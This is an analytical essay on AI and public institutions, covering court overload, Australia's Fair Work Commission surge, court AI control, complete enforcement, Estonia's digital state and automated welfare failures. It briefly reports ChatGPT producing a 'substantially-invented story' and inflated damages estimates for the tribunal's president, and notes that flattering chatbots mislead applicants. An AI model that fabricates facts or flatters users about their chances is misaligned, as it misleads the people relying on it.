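Curl and colleagues argue that cheaper legal documents won't automatically give people cheaper results. Winning depends on doing better than the other side, so if both can produce twice as many motions, neither is better off. They give the example of discovery, in which each side has to hand over relevant documents. Computers made documents easier to search, but there were also far more of them, and lawyers could overwhelm the other side with them. The average litigation costs of large American companies rose from $66 million to $115 million between 2000 and 2008.

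Professional rules are another obstacle. American states allow only lawyers to give legal advice, and it is unclear whether an AI tool breaks this rule. When the non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with New York's debt form, it needed a court order to protect the volunteers, which it later lost on appeal. Utah let new kinds of legal provider operate under looser rules and received only twenty complaints. It later raised its requirements, and the number of providers fell from 39 to 11.

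Curl and colleagues identify human attention as the last bottleneck, since a judge still has to understand the case. They would accept some AI arbitration for people who freely choose it, but think the Constitution probably requires human judges in federal courts.

*Hyperlaw* (Thompson, 2026) points out that AI could also prevent disputes. Suppose someone buys a used van and the battery dies a month later. A cheap AI lawyer could have written a contract that specified who pays. But a cheap lawyer also makes it less risky to leave the question open and fight about it later. Which effect is stronger depends on whether AI lowers the cost of contracts more than the cost of lawsuits.

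Once a dispute has begun, Thompson expects fewer settlements. If the plaintiff thinks the chance of winning an amount $J$ is $p_1$ and the defendant thinks it is $p_2$, they can settle only if

$$(p_1 - p_2)J \le c_1 + c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are their costs of going to trial. Say the claim is for $10,000, the plaintiff estimates a 70 percent chance and the defendant 50 percent. If a trial costs each of them $3,000, the plaintiff will accept anything above $4,000 and the defendant will pay up to $8,000, so they can settle. If AI cuts the cost to $500 each, the plaintiff wants at least $6,500 and the defendant will pay no more than $5,500.

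AI could also help the two sides in a lawsuit settle by giving both a more realistic estimate of their chances. If both thought the plaintiff had a 60 percent chance of winning, they could settle however little a trial would cost. So far, Shah and Levy's data don't fit Thompson's prediction, because the share of self-represented cases that settled rose slightly. Better contracts seem likely to help most in business disputes. They would do little for people in conflict with the government, who can't negotiate terms with the police or the immigration service in advance.

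### Slow courts are a slow check on government

When officials break the law, they can usually carry on until a court stops them. If an agency wrongly cuts off 10,000 people's benefits and the case takes two years instead of one, those people go another year without payments. Repayment later won't help someone who has already lost their home. Delay can also restrain the government, which needs a court's permission to imprison someone for a crime. But for benefits, visas and much else, officials act first and the person affected has to sue, so slow courts tend to favour the state.

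Judges can issue emergency orders within days, but they have to write them in a hurry, when an AI draft is most tempting and there is least time to check it. The challengers to Mississippi's law lost their injunction and must now argue before a different judge. A government can also add to the courts' overload, as the United States did in 2026 when its detention policy led to a flood of habeas petitions. If legislators respond by making it harder to sue, they may start with suits against the state, as Congress did with prisoners' suits.

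### Who controls the court's AI?

Courts that can't keep up will be under pressure to accept whatever AI the government offers. The usual protections of judicial independence don't cover this. American federal judges have their jobs for life and Congress can't cut their pay, but neither rule governs who configures the software that summarises the evidence.

Courts can depend on the executive and still be independent. The marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, but if they refused to enforce one, the refusal would be obvious. A change to an AI's instructions would be much harder to notice. Suppose it raised the government's success rate from 50 to 53 percent. Someone comparing cases from before and after the change would need about 2,200 of each to clearly distinguish the difference from chance. The parties to any one case might not know that the judge had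 used AI. Judges in Los Angeles who are testing a drafting tool called Learned Hand don't have to disclose when they use it, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026).

JudgeGPT shows how a supplier could influence and monitor judges. Its developers worked with the judiciary's own training academy, and their published instructions to the model are harmless. But the judges couldn't see or edit those instructions, which required the model to cite only the cases it was given. Whoever chose the cases could have left out rulings against the government. Mehmood and colleagues report that the system also logged every conversation and that they used the logs for research. A justice ministry with the same access could see which way a judge was leaning before the ruling.

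A court shouldn't count as independent in cases against the government if the executive can secretly change the court's AI or read the questions judges ask it. A court could still use AI safely if the judiciary chose the system, kept the logs to itself, published the system's instructions and tested each update before using it. Judges would also have to be able to stop using the AI. This would be hardest for an overloaded court that relies on AI to get through its cases, because the backlog would return.

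## Laws that assumed few would claim and few would be caught

Courts cope partly because most people with a grievance never sue, and many other public bodies also rely on many people not using them. Forms, queues and worry put people off claiming benefits, requesting government records or complaining about an employer. Police and inspectors miss most breaches of minor rules, because watching for all of them would take far more staff than any government employs. Legislators rarely write either limit into statute, but they set benefits and penalties with a rough idea of how many people will claim and how many offenders the police will catch.

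Suppose a legislature promises $1,000 to each of a million eligible people and budgets $600 million, because only 60 percent usually apply. If AI agents apply for everyone, the same law costs $1 billion. The legislature then has to find another $400 million or cut the payment to $600, although nobody has changed the law or abused it. The effect of a fine changes in much the same way when violations become easier to detect.

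### Australia's Fair Work Commission

The best-documented surge in claims outside the courts is at the Fair Work Commission, the Australian tribunal for unfair dismissal and other workplace disputes. It received a record 44,075 applications in the year to June 2025. The Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) reports 44,039 in the first ten months of the following year, equivalent to about 53,000 a year.

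According to an official email in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *FOI documents for release*, the Commission's members and staff had about 8,100 open cases between them at the end of January 2026, about 50 percent more than a year earlier. Staff processed 57 percent of new applications within three working days, against a target of 90 percent.

The Commission's president, Adam Hatcher, expected its workload to have grown by over 70 percent in three years. Hatcher (2026), in *President's statement*, infers that AI is the main cause. Dismissal claims used to follow the state of the labour market, but stopped doing so at about the time chatbots became popular. The Commission also found AI-generated language in many applications. HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* reports Hatcher's observation that the growth came from the older types of claim, which counts against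 the rival explanation that it came from the new powers the government has given the Commission since 2022.

The Commission also paid consultants to study how people use AI. The consultants surveyed 408 applicants, and about 40 percent said they had used AI to prepare or manage their case, according to HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases* (2026).

That figure allows a rough check on Hatcher's inference. If cases rose by 70 percent, about 41 of every 100 current cases are additional. AI could explain all of these only if nearly everyone who used it would not have applied otherwise. To explain just over half of the growth, this would have to be true of about half the AI users, which is possible but a large share. The required share falls if some applicants hid their AI use, and Commission members did report signs of AI use by at least one side in 50 to 75 percent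 of their recent cases. If 60 percent of applicants used AI, only a third of them would need to be new to explain just over half of the growth.

The same research suggests how AI brings in new applicants. Wolters Kluwer (2026) reports that AI explained the procedure to people and estimated their chances, which made them more confident about applying. AI also directed people who didn't qualify for an unfair dismissal claim to "general protections" claims, which allege dismissal for a forbidden reason such as making a complaint. This fits the figures in the official email. General protections dismissal claims in January 2026 were 78 percent higher than a year earlier, and unfair dismissal claims were 38 percent above their three-year January average.

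Hatcher tried this himself. According to Dynamic Business, he told ChatGPT that he had lost his job and gave it a few basic facts. In under ten minutes he had an application and a witness statement containing "a substantially-invented story", along with advice that he could expect $15,000 to $40,000.

AI caused only part of the Commission's trouble. QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026) reports that the Commission also has to cut about 11 percent from its budget. If the budget had otherwise stayed level, the Commission would have about half as much money per case as it had three years earlier.

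### Which agencies have to answer

Other official figures show busier agencies, but few of them identify AI as a cause. Young (2026), in *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims*, reports that new claims by individuals to British employment tribunals rose by 28 percent while the tribunals closed 6 percent fewer. The queue would therefore have worsened even without the extra claims. A rise in claims doesn't have to overwhelm a tribunal. The state workplace tribunal in New South Wales received 18 percent more cases in 2025 but finished 36 percent more, according to the Industrial Relations Commission of NSW's *The Commission's Annual Report 2025 now available*.

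The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* (2026) mentions similar patterns at New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints authority. Records requests are harder to interpret. American federal agencies received about 1.5 million in fiscal year 2024, a quarter more than the year before, but a large share came from people seeking their own immigration files.

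An agency is most exposed if it must deal with every submission. The Fair Work Ombudsman, a separate Australian body that recovers unpaid wages, can choose which tips to follow up. It received 31,596 anonymous reports in 2025–26, up 23 percent, and recovered $453 million, up 27 percent, according to Dynamic Business' *Anonymous reports to the Fair Work Ombudsman hit a record high*. More tips may have given it more good cases to choose from. A tribunal can't pick its cases, because each applicant has a right to an answer.

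American agencies have to respond to the significant arguments in public comments on proposed rules, but they don't have to count how many comments make each one. A million copies of one letter need only one reply. If AI words each letter differently, staff have to work out that the letters make the same argument, although AI can help them with that too.

### Valid claims, weak claims and floods

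As in the courts, some of the new claims are valid ones that people would once have dropped. The right response is to hire staff, or to admit that the law entitles people to more than the government will pay for.

Weak claims come from people who sincerely believe they have a case. The consultants' report distinguishes "GenAI-assisted" applicants, who check the AI's work and ask it to argue against them, from "GenAI-dependent" ones, who accept a confident answer. Both kinds reach the Commission, but the report found that dependent users were more likely to bring claims with little merit and to expect too much money. Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case* contrasts that victory with a claim that cost another worker $1,230.

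People who deliberately flood an agency don't need any single submission to succeed. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all websites alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them under invented names, using software far simpler than today's AI. People who object to a planning application may only want to delay it. A builder who pays interest every month may abandon a project while the council reads 500 letters, even if the council would have rejected every objection.

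A worried neighbour and a rival developer can submit the same polished objection, and an overloaded agency lacks the time to tell them apart. Checking that a real person sent each objection would stop invented names, but not a campaign that persuades 500 real people to send one with a click.

### Whom effort keeps out

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan (2018) argue in *Administrative Burden* that paperwork often discourages the wrong people from claiming help, contrary to the defence that it discourages those who don't much need it. They describe three kinds of burden: finding out that a programme exists and who qualifies, complying with its demands for forms and documents, and coping with stress and stigma. People who are ill, poor or already overwhelmed find all of this harder than someone who can pay an accountant or take a morning off work, and they often need the programme more. Herd and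 Moynihan add that politicians sometimes create burdens on purpose, to shrink a programme they don't want to cut openly.

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, found that when the American government closed local Social Security offices, the number of people receiving disability benefits nearby fell by 16 percent. The effect was largest for applicants with moderately severe conditions and little education, whom a legislature would be unlikely to exclude on purpose.

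The Australian research found that AI lowered the "administrative, cognitive and emotional barriers" that had led people to give up before applying. These barriers are close to Herd and Moynihan's three costs, so some of the Commission's new applicants are probably people whom the old system failed. But AI may also create a new burden, because people who can't use it well will look worse if officials come to expect polished applications. About 60 percent of the AI users in the survey relied on free versions.

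Howell (2026), in *Generative AI Spam Clogs the Paths to Justice*, would replace the lost effort with a charge on AI-generated filings, refundable if the tribunal accepts the case. If the charge is $d$ and the chance of acceptance is $q$, the expected cost is

$$(1-q)d$$

With a $200 charge for failed claims, someone with a 90 percent chance of success expects to lose $20, and someone with a 10 percent chance expects to lose $180. This deters weak claims better than a flat fee does. However, applicants rely on their own estimate of their chances, so if a flattering chatbot tells the second person that the chance is 90 percent, they will expect to lose only $20. The charge also shuts out people with good claims but no savings, as a court fee does. Charging only for AI-generated filings would encourage people to hide their use of AI.

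The Commission has taken a milder approach. Since 20 October 2026, people who use AI to prepare a document have had to disclose it and check the contents themselves, without using a second AI tool. The Commission can disregard a document that breaks these rules, order costs or dismiss the case, but disclosure alone does not count against anyone. Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026) points out that the rules come too late to affect the main cause, because AI has the most influence while people are deciding whether to apply.

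A pilot scheme may help more with weak claims. Staff contact both sides within about 14 days, explain the law and try to settle the dispute, often before the employer has responded. The Commission says early results suggest many cases can end quickly this way. A sincere applicant who has heard only from a chatbot may well listen to an official, but the scheme won't stop someone who wants to waste the Commission's time.

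### Complete enforcement and the Tesla recall

Hammond argues that detecting and penalising nearly every breach of existing law would be close to totalitarian. Most people regularly break minor rules, such as by driving slightly too fast, paying a babysitter in cash without reporting it, or building a shed without a permit. They can get on with their lives because the authorities rarely notice or care.

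Tesla's 2022 recall over rolling stops is a small example of how automation can end this tolerance. The company's Full Self-Driving Beta software could let a car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour. It did so only when visibility was good, the roads had speed limits of 30 miles an hour or less, and it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. State laws require a full stop, but many human drivers do the same and police seldom fine them. After meetings with the federal road safety regulator in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused.

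The regulator only had to persuade Tesla to change one setting, whereas police would have had to watch thousands of junctions to make 54,000 human drivers stop fully. The software also turned the habit of rolling through stop signs into a written policy. A police officer can ignore a driver who does this on an empty road, but a regulator can hardly approve a product that breaks the law by design. The same may happen elsewhere as people hand more tasks to AI agents. For example, an agent that hires a babysitter will either handle the tax correctly or leave a record that it didn't.

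Still, the recall supports only part of Hammond's argument, that officials who tolerate a breach by people may not tolerate it in software. It was far from totalitarian. Nobody paid a fine, owners could still roll through the junction without stopping when they drove themselves, and the regulator did not have to watch anyone. Making the car stop fully may also protect a cyclist whom the cameras miss.

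### Does complete enforcement have to be oppressive?

Free countries already enforce some laws almost completely. The American tax agency estimates that people misreport about 1 percent of their wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but about 55 percent of income that nobody else reports. Few Americans think taxing wages this way is totalitarian, even if they dislike paying. Complete enforcement is easier to accept when the rule is clear, the penalty is modest and the state needs only a limited set of records.

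Incomplete enforcement can also be unjust, because someone has to choose which offenders to stop and may do so out of prejudice. Pierson, Simoiu and colleagues (2020), in *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States*, examined almost 100 million traffic stops. Black drivers made up a smaller share of those stopped after dark, when officers have more trouble seeing a driver's race. This suggests bias in daylight stops. A camera that recorded every speeding driver would remove the choice of whom to stop, provided the government put cameras in rich and poor districts alike.

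These benefits depend on changing the penalties. If the chance of detection is $p$ and the fine is $F$, the expected cost of an offence is $pF$. A $200 fine with a 1 percent chance of detection costs an offender $2 on average:

$$0.01 \times \$200 = \$2$$

If a speeding fine is $200 and 1% of offences are detected, a driver who speeds 300 times a year pays about $600. If every offence were detected, the same driver would owe $60,000, although the legislature never voted for a hundredfold increase. Cutting the fine to $2 would keep the average at $600, and what a driver pays would no longer depend on luck.

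Dividing every fine by 100 would work only if the old fines were right. In a classic 1968 economic analysis, Gary Becker argued in effect that a fine should equal the harm from an offence divided by the chance of detection. A $200 fine with a 1 percent chance of detection is therefore right if each offence does $2 of harm. If each offence does $20 of harm, the old fine was too low, and the new one should be $20 if detection is certain. To set the new fine, lawmakers would have to decide how harmful the offence is, which they could avoid when enforcement was rare.

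Other penalties can't be divided into smaller ones. A British driver usually gets three points for a minor speeding offence and can lose their licence for reaching 12 points within three years. If every offence were detected, many drivers would lose theirs within a week. Courts can't impose part of a criminal record either, so legislators would have to remove some offences from the criminal law.

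Hammond's case is strongest on the surveillance that full enforcement would require. To catch nearly every unreported babysitting payment or use of illegal drugs at home, the state would have to monitor people's purchases, messages and homes. Lower penalties wouldn't undo that loss of privacy. His claim is therefore convincing for laws about private behaviour, but much less so for wage taxes or speeding on public roads.

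### Can legislatures keep up?

President Ulysses Grant said in 1869 that he knew of no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly. If cameras fined half the electorate for speeding every week, politicians would probably change the speed limit within months. Strict enforcement is less likely to lead to repeal when the law mainly affects an unpopular minority. If police had been able to detect every gay relationship when they were illegal, the people most affected might have been in prison instead of campaigning for reform.

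Legislatures are often slow even when little is at stake. In 1982 Idaho let cyclists treat a stop sign as a yield sign, which brought the law closer to what many already did. No other state passed a similar law until Delaware in 2017.

Australia responded faster to AI-assisted claims. *New laws respond to FWC increased caseload* (Rose, 2026) describes a June 2026 bill that would let the Fair Work Commission decide some cases from written documents alone and restrict people who repeatedly bring baseless claims. The bill came three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, while the Commission's own disclosure rules took about seven months from draft to enforcement. Agencies can change their procedures quickly, but only legislators can set entitlements and penalties.

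Police can soften a law without waiting for legislators. In England and Wales, police chiefs generally advise against penalising drivers who exceed the limit by less than 10 percent plus 2 miles an hour. A published tolerance works well as long as it applies to everyone, but the officials who set it can withdraw it. It would be safer for legislators to forbid using a new detection system for an old offence until they have voted on the penalty.

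Bullock and colleagues list automating officials' discretion among the main ways AI could change government. If software issues every fine, nobody can let off a driver who was rushing to hospital. If officials review the software's findings and choose which to act on, they can still show mercy, but they can also still persecute people.

### Detecting everyone and punishing a few

A ruler who can detect every offence may find it more useful to record them all and punish only critics than to punish everyone. Suppose 900 of a government's 1,000 critics each broke one minor rule in the past year. If the government detects 1 percent of offences, it has a case against about nine of them, but if it detects every offence, it has a case against all 900. It can then truthfully tell those critics that they broke the law, while leaving its supporters alone.

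Rulers have long searched ordinary records for grounds to punish opponents. The day before Turkish police detained İmamoğlu, the Istanbul mayor, Istanbul University annulled his degree, which he would need to become president, over alleged irregularities in a transfer he had made in 1990. A government that detected every violation would have similar material on almost everyone, including people who only later became a threat. People who know the government has such a file on them may keep quiet without being punished.

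Independent judges offer less protection against selective prosecution than against invented charges. If the evidence is real and the law is valid, an honest judge may have to convict. American defendants can argue that prosecutors singled them out. But under *United States v. Armstrong*, a 1996 Supreme Court ruling, they can demand the government's files only after producing some evidence that prosecutors spared similar people, and few defendants have such evidence.

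Complete detection could make this defence easier to prove, because the state would have a record of everyone it spared. If it fined 2 percent of all recorded offenders but 40 percent of those who had signed a petition against the government, comparing the two rates would expose the bias. But defendants or an independent auditor would need access to those records, and a government that punishes selectively has good reason to refuse it.

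## Public services delivered by software

Agencies could handle a flood of claims more easily if software decided them as quickly as AI can write them. Hammond's model for this is Estonia, whose administration is described as "government-as-API" in his interview with Forethought. An application programming interface, or API, lets one program send requests to another in an agreed format. A government that works this way accepts such requests for its data and decisions. Your software could retrieve what you owe from the tax office, file the return and receive the assessment, with no official involved.

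In the Foundation for American Innovation's *DOGEmaxing* (2025), Hammond recalls first writing about Estonia in 2015 as an example of how software could replace bureaucracy. He wanted governments to streamline their core services, which he thought would let private platforms take over some of them. Estonia has done much of the streamlining but kept the services public. It is therefore a good test of premise 3, which holds that AI will lower costs faster than institutions can adapt.

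### One request in Estonia

Suppose Mari, who lives in Tartu, wants to renew her driving licence. She logs in to the Transport Administration's website with her ID card and a PIN. The card's chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a random number from the website. The website checks the signature against a certificate that the state issued to her.

The Transport Administration also needs Mari's current details, which are in the population register, and proof that she is fit to drive, which is a doctor's certificate in the national health system. The Administration's software requests both through X-Road, Estonia's data exchange. Every organisation on X-Road runs a gateway called a security server. The Administration's server signs and encrypts the request for Mari's details and sends it directly to the population register's server. That server checks whether the register's owner allows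 this agency to make this kind of request, then signs and returns the answer. Both servers keep a time-stamped record. X-Road keeps a central list of members and their keys, but no central database of personal data.

Mari doesn't have to type in her address, because of what Estonians call the once-only rule. As President Alar Karis explained at Chatham House, the government shouldn't ask people for information they have already given it. Mari checks the details, pays the fee and signs with a second PIN, which is legally equivalent to signing by hand. (Karis said he once dismissed a minister this way while on a podium in Germany.)

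Mari can later open a "data tracker" on the state portal to see which agencies looked at her records and when. Statecraft's *What Can We Learn From Estonia?* lists this as one of the system's attractions for citizens, but the tracker covers only databases whose owners have connected to it.

Estonia is preparing for requests that come from software instead of people. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, a plan from the state's information system authority (RIA), would let business software deal with government systems automatically and in real time. In June 2026 the prime minister also backed official identities for AI agents. According to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), a person could let an agent view their data but not change it, or make payments only up to a set limit. Officials could check afterwards who had authorised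 each action.

Such identities would not reduce the number of valid claims, but software can process these claims when the registers contain enough information to decide them, as they do for most licence renewals. A planning dispute still needs a person to weigh the arguments.

### How much time does it save?

Estonia's promoters have credited X-Road with saving 1,407 years of working time in a single year. The estimate assumes that 5 percent of requests replace a contact between people and that each of these saves 15 minutes. With about 986 million requests, the saving is

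$$986{,}000{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.25 \approx 12.3 \text{ million hours}$$

Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a calendar year gives 1,407 years of round-the-clock work. With a working year of 1,800 hours, the same assumptions would give about 6,800 years.

The larger problem is that the 5 percent and the 15 minutes are assumptions. If the true share were 1 percent, the saving would fall by four-fifths. Software makes many requests that no official would have made by letter or phone, so the saving may be growing more slowly than the traffic. The estimate also leaves out the cost of building and running the system.

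Another popular claim is that digital signatures save Estonia 2 percent of GDP a year. This figure seems to come from the claim that they save each person five working days a year, since five days is 2 percent of a 250-day working year. But saved time adds to GDP only if people use it to produce something. Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, has made a more modest forecast that a new database for drafting laws will save officials 1,855 working days a year, roughly the work of eight people.

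Estonia's digital public services are convenient and have worked at national scale for more than two decades. The headline estimates of their savings are too speculative to show how much another country would gain by copying them.

### Who decides when software decides

In a 2002 article, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers had moved decisions away from the officials who meet the public. In a street-level bureaucracy, a police officer stops a driver and decides whether to issue a fine. In a screen-level one, an official still handles the case but must follow the questions and options on a computer screen. In a system-level bureaucracy, a camera reads the number plate and software sends the fine. The remaining staff design the system, maintain it or answer questions about it.

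In a system-level bureaucracy, discretion passes from individual officials to the people who turn the law into code. They have to decide in advance what counts as income or which documents are compulsory. Their mistakes can also affect more cases and be harder to notice. If 1,000 officials decide 100 cases each and ten of them misread a rule, they will get up to 1,000 cases wrong, and someone may notice that other offices decide differently. If the designer of a shared system misreads the rule, all 100,000 decisions could be wrong in the same way.

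An online portal can block applications that the law requires an agency to accept. Ivo Pilving, an Estonian Supreme Court judge, describes the case of a man named Tammer who applied to the police through such a portal. He needed a psychiatrist's certificate but could not get an appointment in time, and the portal refused applications with missing documents. Estonian law requires agencies to accept incomplete applications and set a deadline for completing them, so the court excused his late application. Other applicants might believe the error message and give up, but the majority did not find the portal's design unlawful. A dissenting opinion argued that portals should accept incomplete applications and help people correct them.

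Estonian agencies had been automating decisions for years when the country's parliament, the Riigikogu, passed a general law on the subject in June 2026, by 46 votes to 7. The law requires agencies to tell people how an automated procedure works, so that they know why they received a decision and how to challenge it. *Arvamus eelnõule* (2026), the University of Tartu law faculty's opinion on the bill, had objected that automated systems sort people into preset categories instead of weighing each case, and that the government had paid too little attention to the effects on fundamental rights.

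AI agents could soften this objection because they can consider facts that their designers didn't anticipate. An agent could read Tammer's explanation, see that the next appointment with a psychiatrist was in six weeks and give him eight weeks. Bullock and colleagues give an example from the American tax agency, which automatically audits people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers. Their returns are simple enough for fixed rules to check, which is partly why Black single mothers face so many audits. A more capable AI could ignore trivial discrepancies and examine the complicated returns of the rich.

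Fixed rules have an advantage over agents because anyone can read them. A lawyer can test a published formula on a client's figures and show exactly where it goes wrong. An agent's decision may depend on how the client phrased a letter, and the reasons the agent gives may not be the real ones. An agent's ability to use judgement also doesn't make it independent of the ministry that runs it. An official who thinks an instruction is cruel can delay, make an exception or call a journalist, whereas a ministry could change the instructions of every copy of an agent in an afternoon.

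Bullock and colleagues consider two ways to organise AI agents that deliver public services. One is a single system that copies itself as needed and shares information internally. The other resembles a traditional bureaucracy, with separate agents in separate offices. They warn that without deliberate arrangements for outside input, control will pass to very few people. Separate offices may not prevent this if every agent runs on the same model and one department writes all the instructions.

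### What government trials have found

Most published trials have tested AI as an office assistant, a much easier job than deciding cases. In the largest, the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for three months in late 2024. Participants estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 percent of working time, according to the government's June 2025 report, but the trial had no comparison group working without Copilot. In Pennsylvania, 175 state employees who had chosen to use ChatGPT estimated that it saved them 95 minutes on the days they used it.

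A 2025 evaluation by Britain's Department for Business and Trade covered 1,000 Copilot licences and included tasks that evaluators observed. Staff using Copilot summarised and wrote faster, but those who used it to analyse data in Excel were slower and did worse work than those who didn't. About a fifth of survey respondents had noticed invented information in Copilot's output. The department found no solid evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

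These trials used software that is now two years old, so they probably understate what current models can do. Their methods are a more lasting weakness. Someone who drafts a letter in five minutes instead of fifteen may spend the ten minutes saved on unimportant emails, or a colleague may spend that time correcting the letter. The 2026 court experiments in Los Angeles and Pakistan, in which people still made the decisions, provide better evidence because researchers assigned the tools at random.

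Estonia's unemployment office has been cautious in its use of machine learning. Since 2020, a model called OTT has estimated how likely each jobseeker is to find work and shown counsellors ten factors behind each estimate. The Chancellor of Justice of Estonia (2026), an independent official who checks whether laws and agencies respect people's rights, sent advisers to watch counsellors use the model. They found no violation of rights, partly because the counsellor always makes the decision. The Chancellor still asked the office to explain the model better on its website.

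### Robodebt

The worst known failures of software in public services happened without advanced AI. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave annual totals. The software divided each total by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

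Suppose someone was unemployed for the first half of a year and then earned $26,000 in the second half. Averaged over the whole year, that is $1,000 a fortnight. If the person had truthfully reported no income while on benefits, the software would calculate $13,000 of apparently undeclared earnings. The error was worst for people with irregular work, who are also more likely to need benefits.

Officials had long used averages as a clue, but they then checked the real figures, often with the employer. Robodebt left this to the recipients, who had to find payslips that could be several years old. If they couldn't, the department used the average. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. As premise 2 suggests, the labour of checking had limited how many people the department could pursue, and automation removed that limit.

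The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023 and reported that lawyers in the responsible department had warned as early as 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Parents who received childcare benefit had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. If they had paid slightly too little, or couldn't prove what they had paid, the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back. A shortfall of a few hundred euros could become a debt of tens of thousands, and some families lost their homes.

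From 2013, a self-learning model helped choose whom to investigate by giving applications a risk score, and not having Dutch nationality raised the score. An official reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand but couldn't see why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*. The review therefore did little to correct the model, and the score may have made honest parents look suspicious.

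A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The inquiry blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts. Most of the harm came from harsh rules that applied once an investigation had begun, so a fairer model would have spread the harm more evenly but not prevented it.

### Fingerprints and food in India

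The best experimental evidence comes from India, where the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested biometric checks in two large randomised trials. In one trial, the state of Andhra Pradesh introduced biometric "Smartcards" for paying pensions and wages from a public jobs programme, in random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. Wages arrived faster, and workers' earnings from the programme rose by about a quarter with no increase in government spending, because officials and middlemen stole less. The cards did not make it harder for people to access these benefits.

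The second trial, in Jharkhand, covered subsidised food for 15 million people. Requiring a fingerprint check at ration shops did not reduce theft. For people who hadn't linked an official ID to their ration card, it cut the value of the food they received by 10 percent. The state later used the electronic records to reduce deliveries to shops that should have had grain left over. Theft then fell sharply, but so did the amount that legitimate recipients got.

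Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand used similar technology for different purposes. Andhra Pradesh focused on getting money to people and kept paying many who had no card. Jharkhand focused on stopping improper claims, and a person who failed the identity check could go home without food. The comparison is imperfect because wages and grain are stolen in different ways, but it suggests that how a programme treats people it cannot verify matters at least as much as the technology it uses.

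### Why some systems did more harm than others

Legality only partly distinguishes these cases, because a clear law would have prevented Robodebt but can also authorise a cruel system. Robodebt had no valid legal basis, but the Netherlands' highest administrative court approved the Dutch recoveries for years, until it decided in October 2019 that the law had allowed milder treatment all along. India's Supreme Court upheld the use of biometric identification for welfare in 2018.

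Who bears the burden of proof is a better guide. When Mari renews her licence, the state finds the evidence in its own registers. The Australian and Dutch systems made people prove their innocence with documents they might no longer have, and Jharkhand's made them prove their identity with fingerprints that manual work may have worn away. A useful test for any automated service is what happens when data are missing. If payments continue while an official investigates, an error costs the government some money, but if they stop, the loss falls on someone who may have no savings.

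People in Australia and the Netherlands could appeal, but a successful appeal did little for anyone else. Australian tribunal members repeatedly ruled against income averaging. The department accepted each loss without appealing to a higher level, where rulings are public, and kept using the method on everyone else. Correcting only the case under appeal might make sense when one official has made a mistake. When a shared formula is wrong, a successful appeal should oblige the agency to suspend the formula and review everyone it affected.

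Access to records affected how quickly people could discover mistakes. Many people who received debt notices under Australia's Robodebt scheme didn't know that the government had averaged their income, and some Dutch parents caught up in the childcare benefits scandal received their own files with whole pages blacked out. Estonians can see who consulted their data, which makes it easier to challenge a mistake. But the access log doesn't explain how an agency reached its decision, and people need that explanation too.

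### The same system under a worse government

In 1940 the Netherlands had one of Europe's most thorough population registers, and it recorded religion. German occupiers used it to find Jews, which the clerks who compiled it before the war had not intended. About three-quarters of Dutch Jews died in the Holocaust, compared with about a quarter of those in France. Historians give several reasons for the difference, but the register made the occupiers' work much easier. In 1943 members of the resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry but destroyed only a minority of its cards.

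Modern registers contain far more than older ones, and AI could read all of them. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security, 2025) argues that AI increases the power of whoever uses it, whether they want to distribute power or concentrate it. The United Arab Emirates shows that good digital services don't require democracy.

Estonia's safeguards have already had a mild test and did not work well. From January 2024 to February 2025, several agencies made tens of thousands of queries to banks through a new system, the Enforcement Register, and some obtained full account statements. Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, Ülle Madise, found that the register had no founding regulation, the laws on access were ambiguous, and nobody outside the agencies was checking their use of it. ERR News' *Justice chancellor* reports that agencies with access to an older system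 had automatically received access to the new one.

Account holders could not see the queries in the data tracker because the Enforcement Register wasn't connected to it. The government issued the missing regulation a week after Madise's July 2025 proposal, and the following month it drafted a law to connect the register to the tracker. A separate bill was meant to clarify which agencies could see bank data, but ERR News later reported that Madise considered that bill unconstitutional too. The bank LHV demanded €247 million from the state's anti-money-laundering unit over 1,289 allegedly unlawful views of bank statements, according to Baltic News' *LHV demanding damages of €247 million from FIU over banking data access*.

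These officials found a convenient tool and used it before parliament had set the limits, but nothing suggests that they wanted to harm democracy. Liberties' *Rule of Law Report 2026* (2026) says that Estonian ministries have pushed security and efficiency projects, sometimes without enough openness, while courts and oversight bodies acted as safeguards. Those safeguards depend on the government answering the Chancellor's letters and obeying judges.

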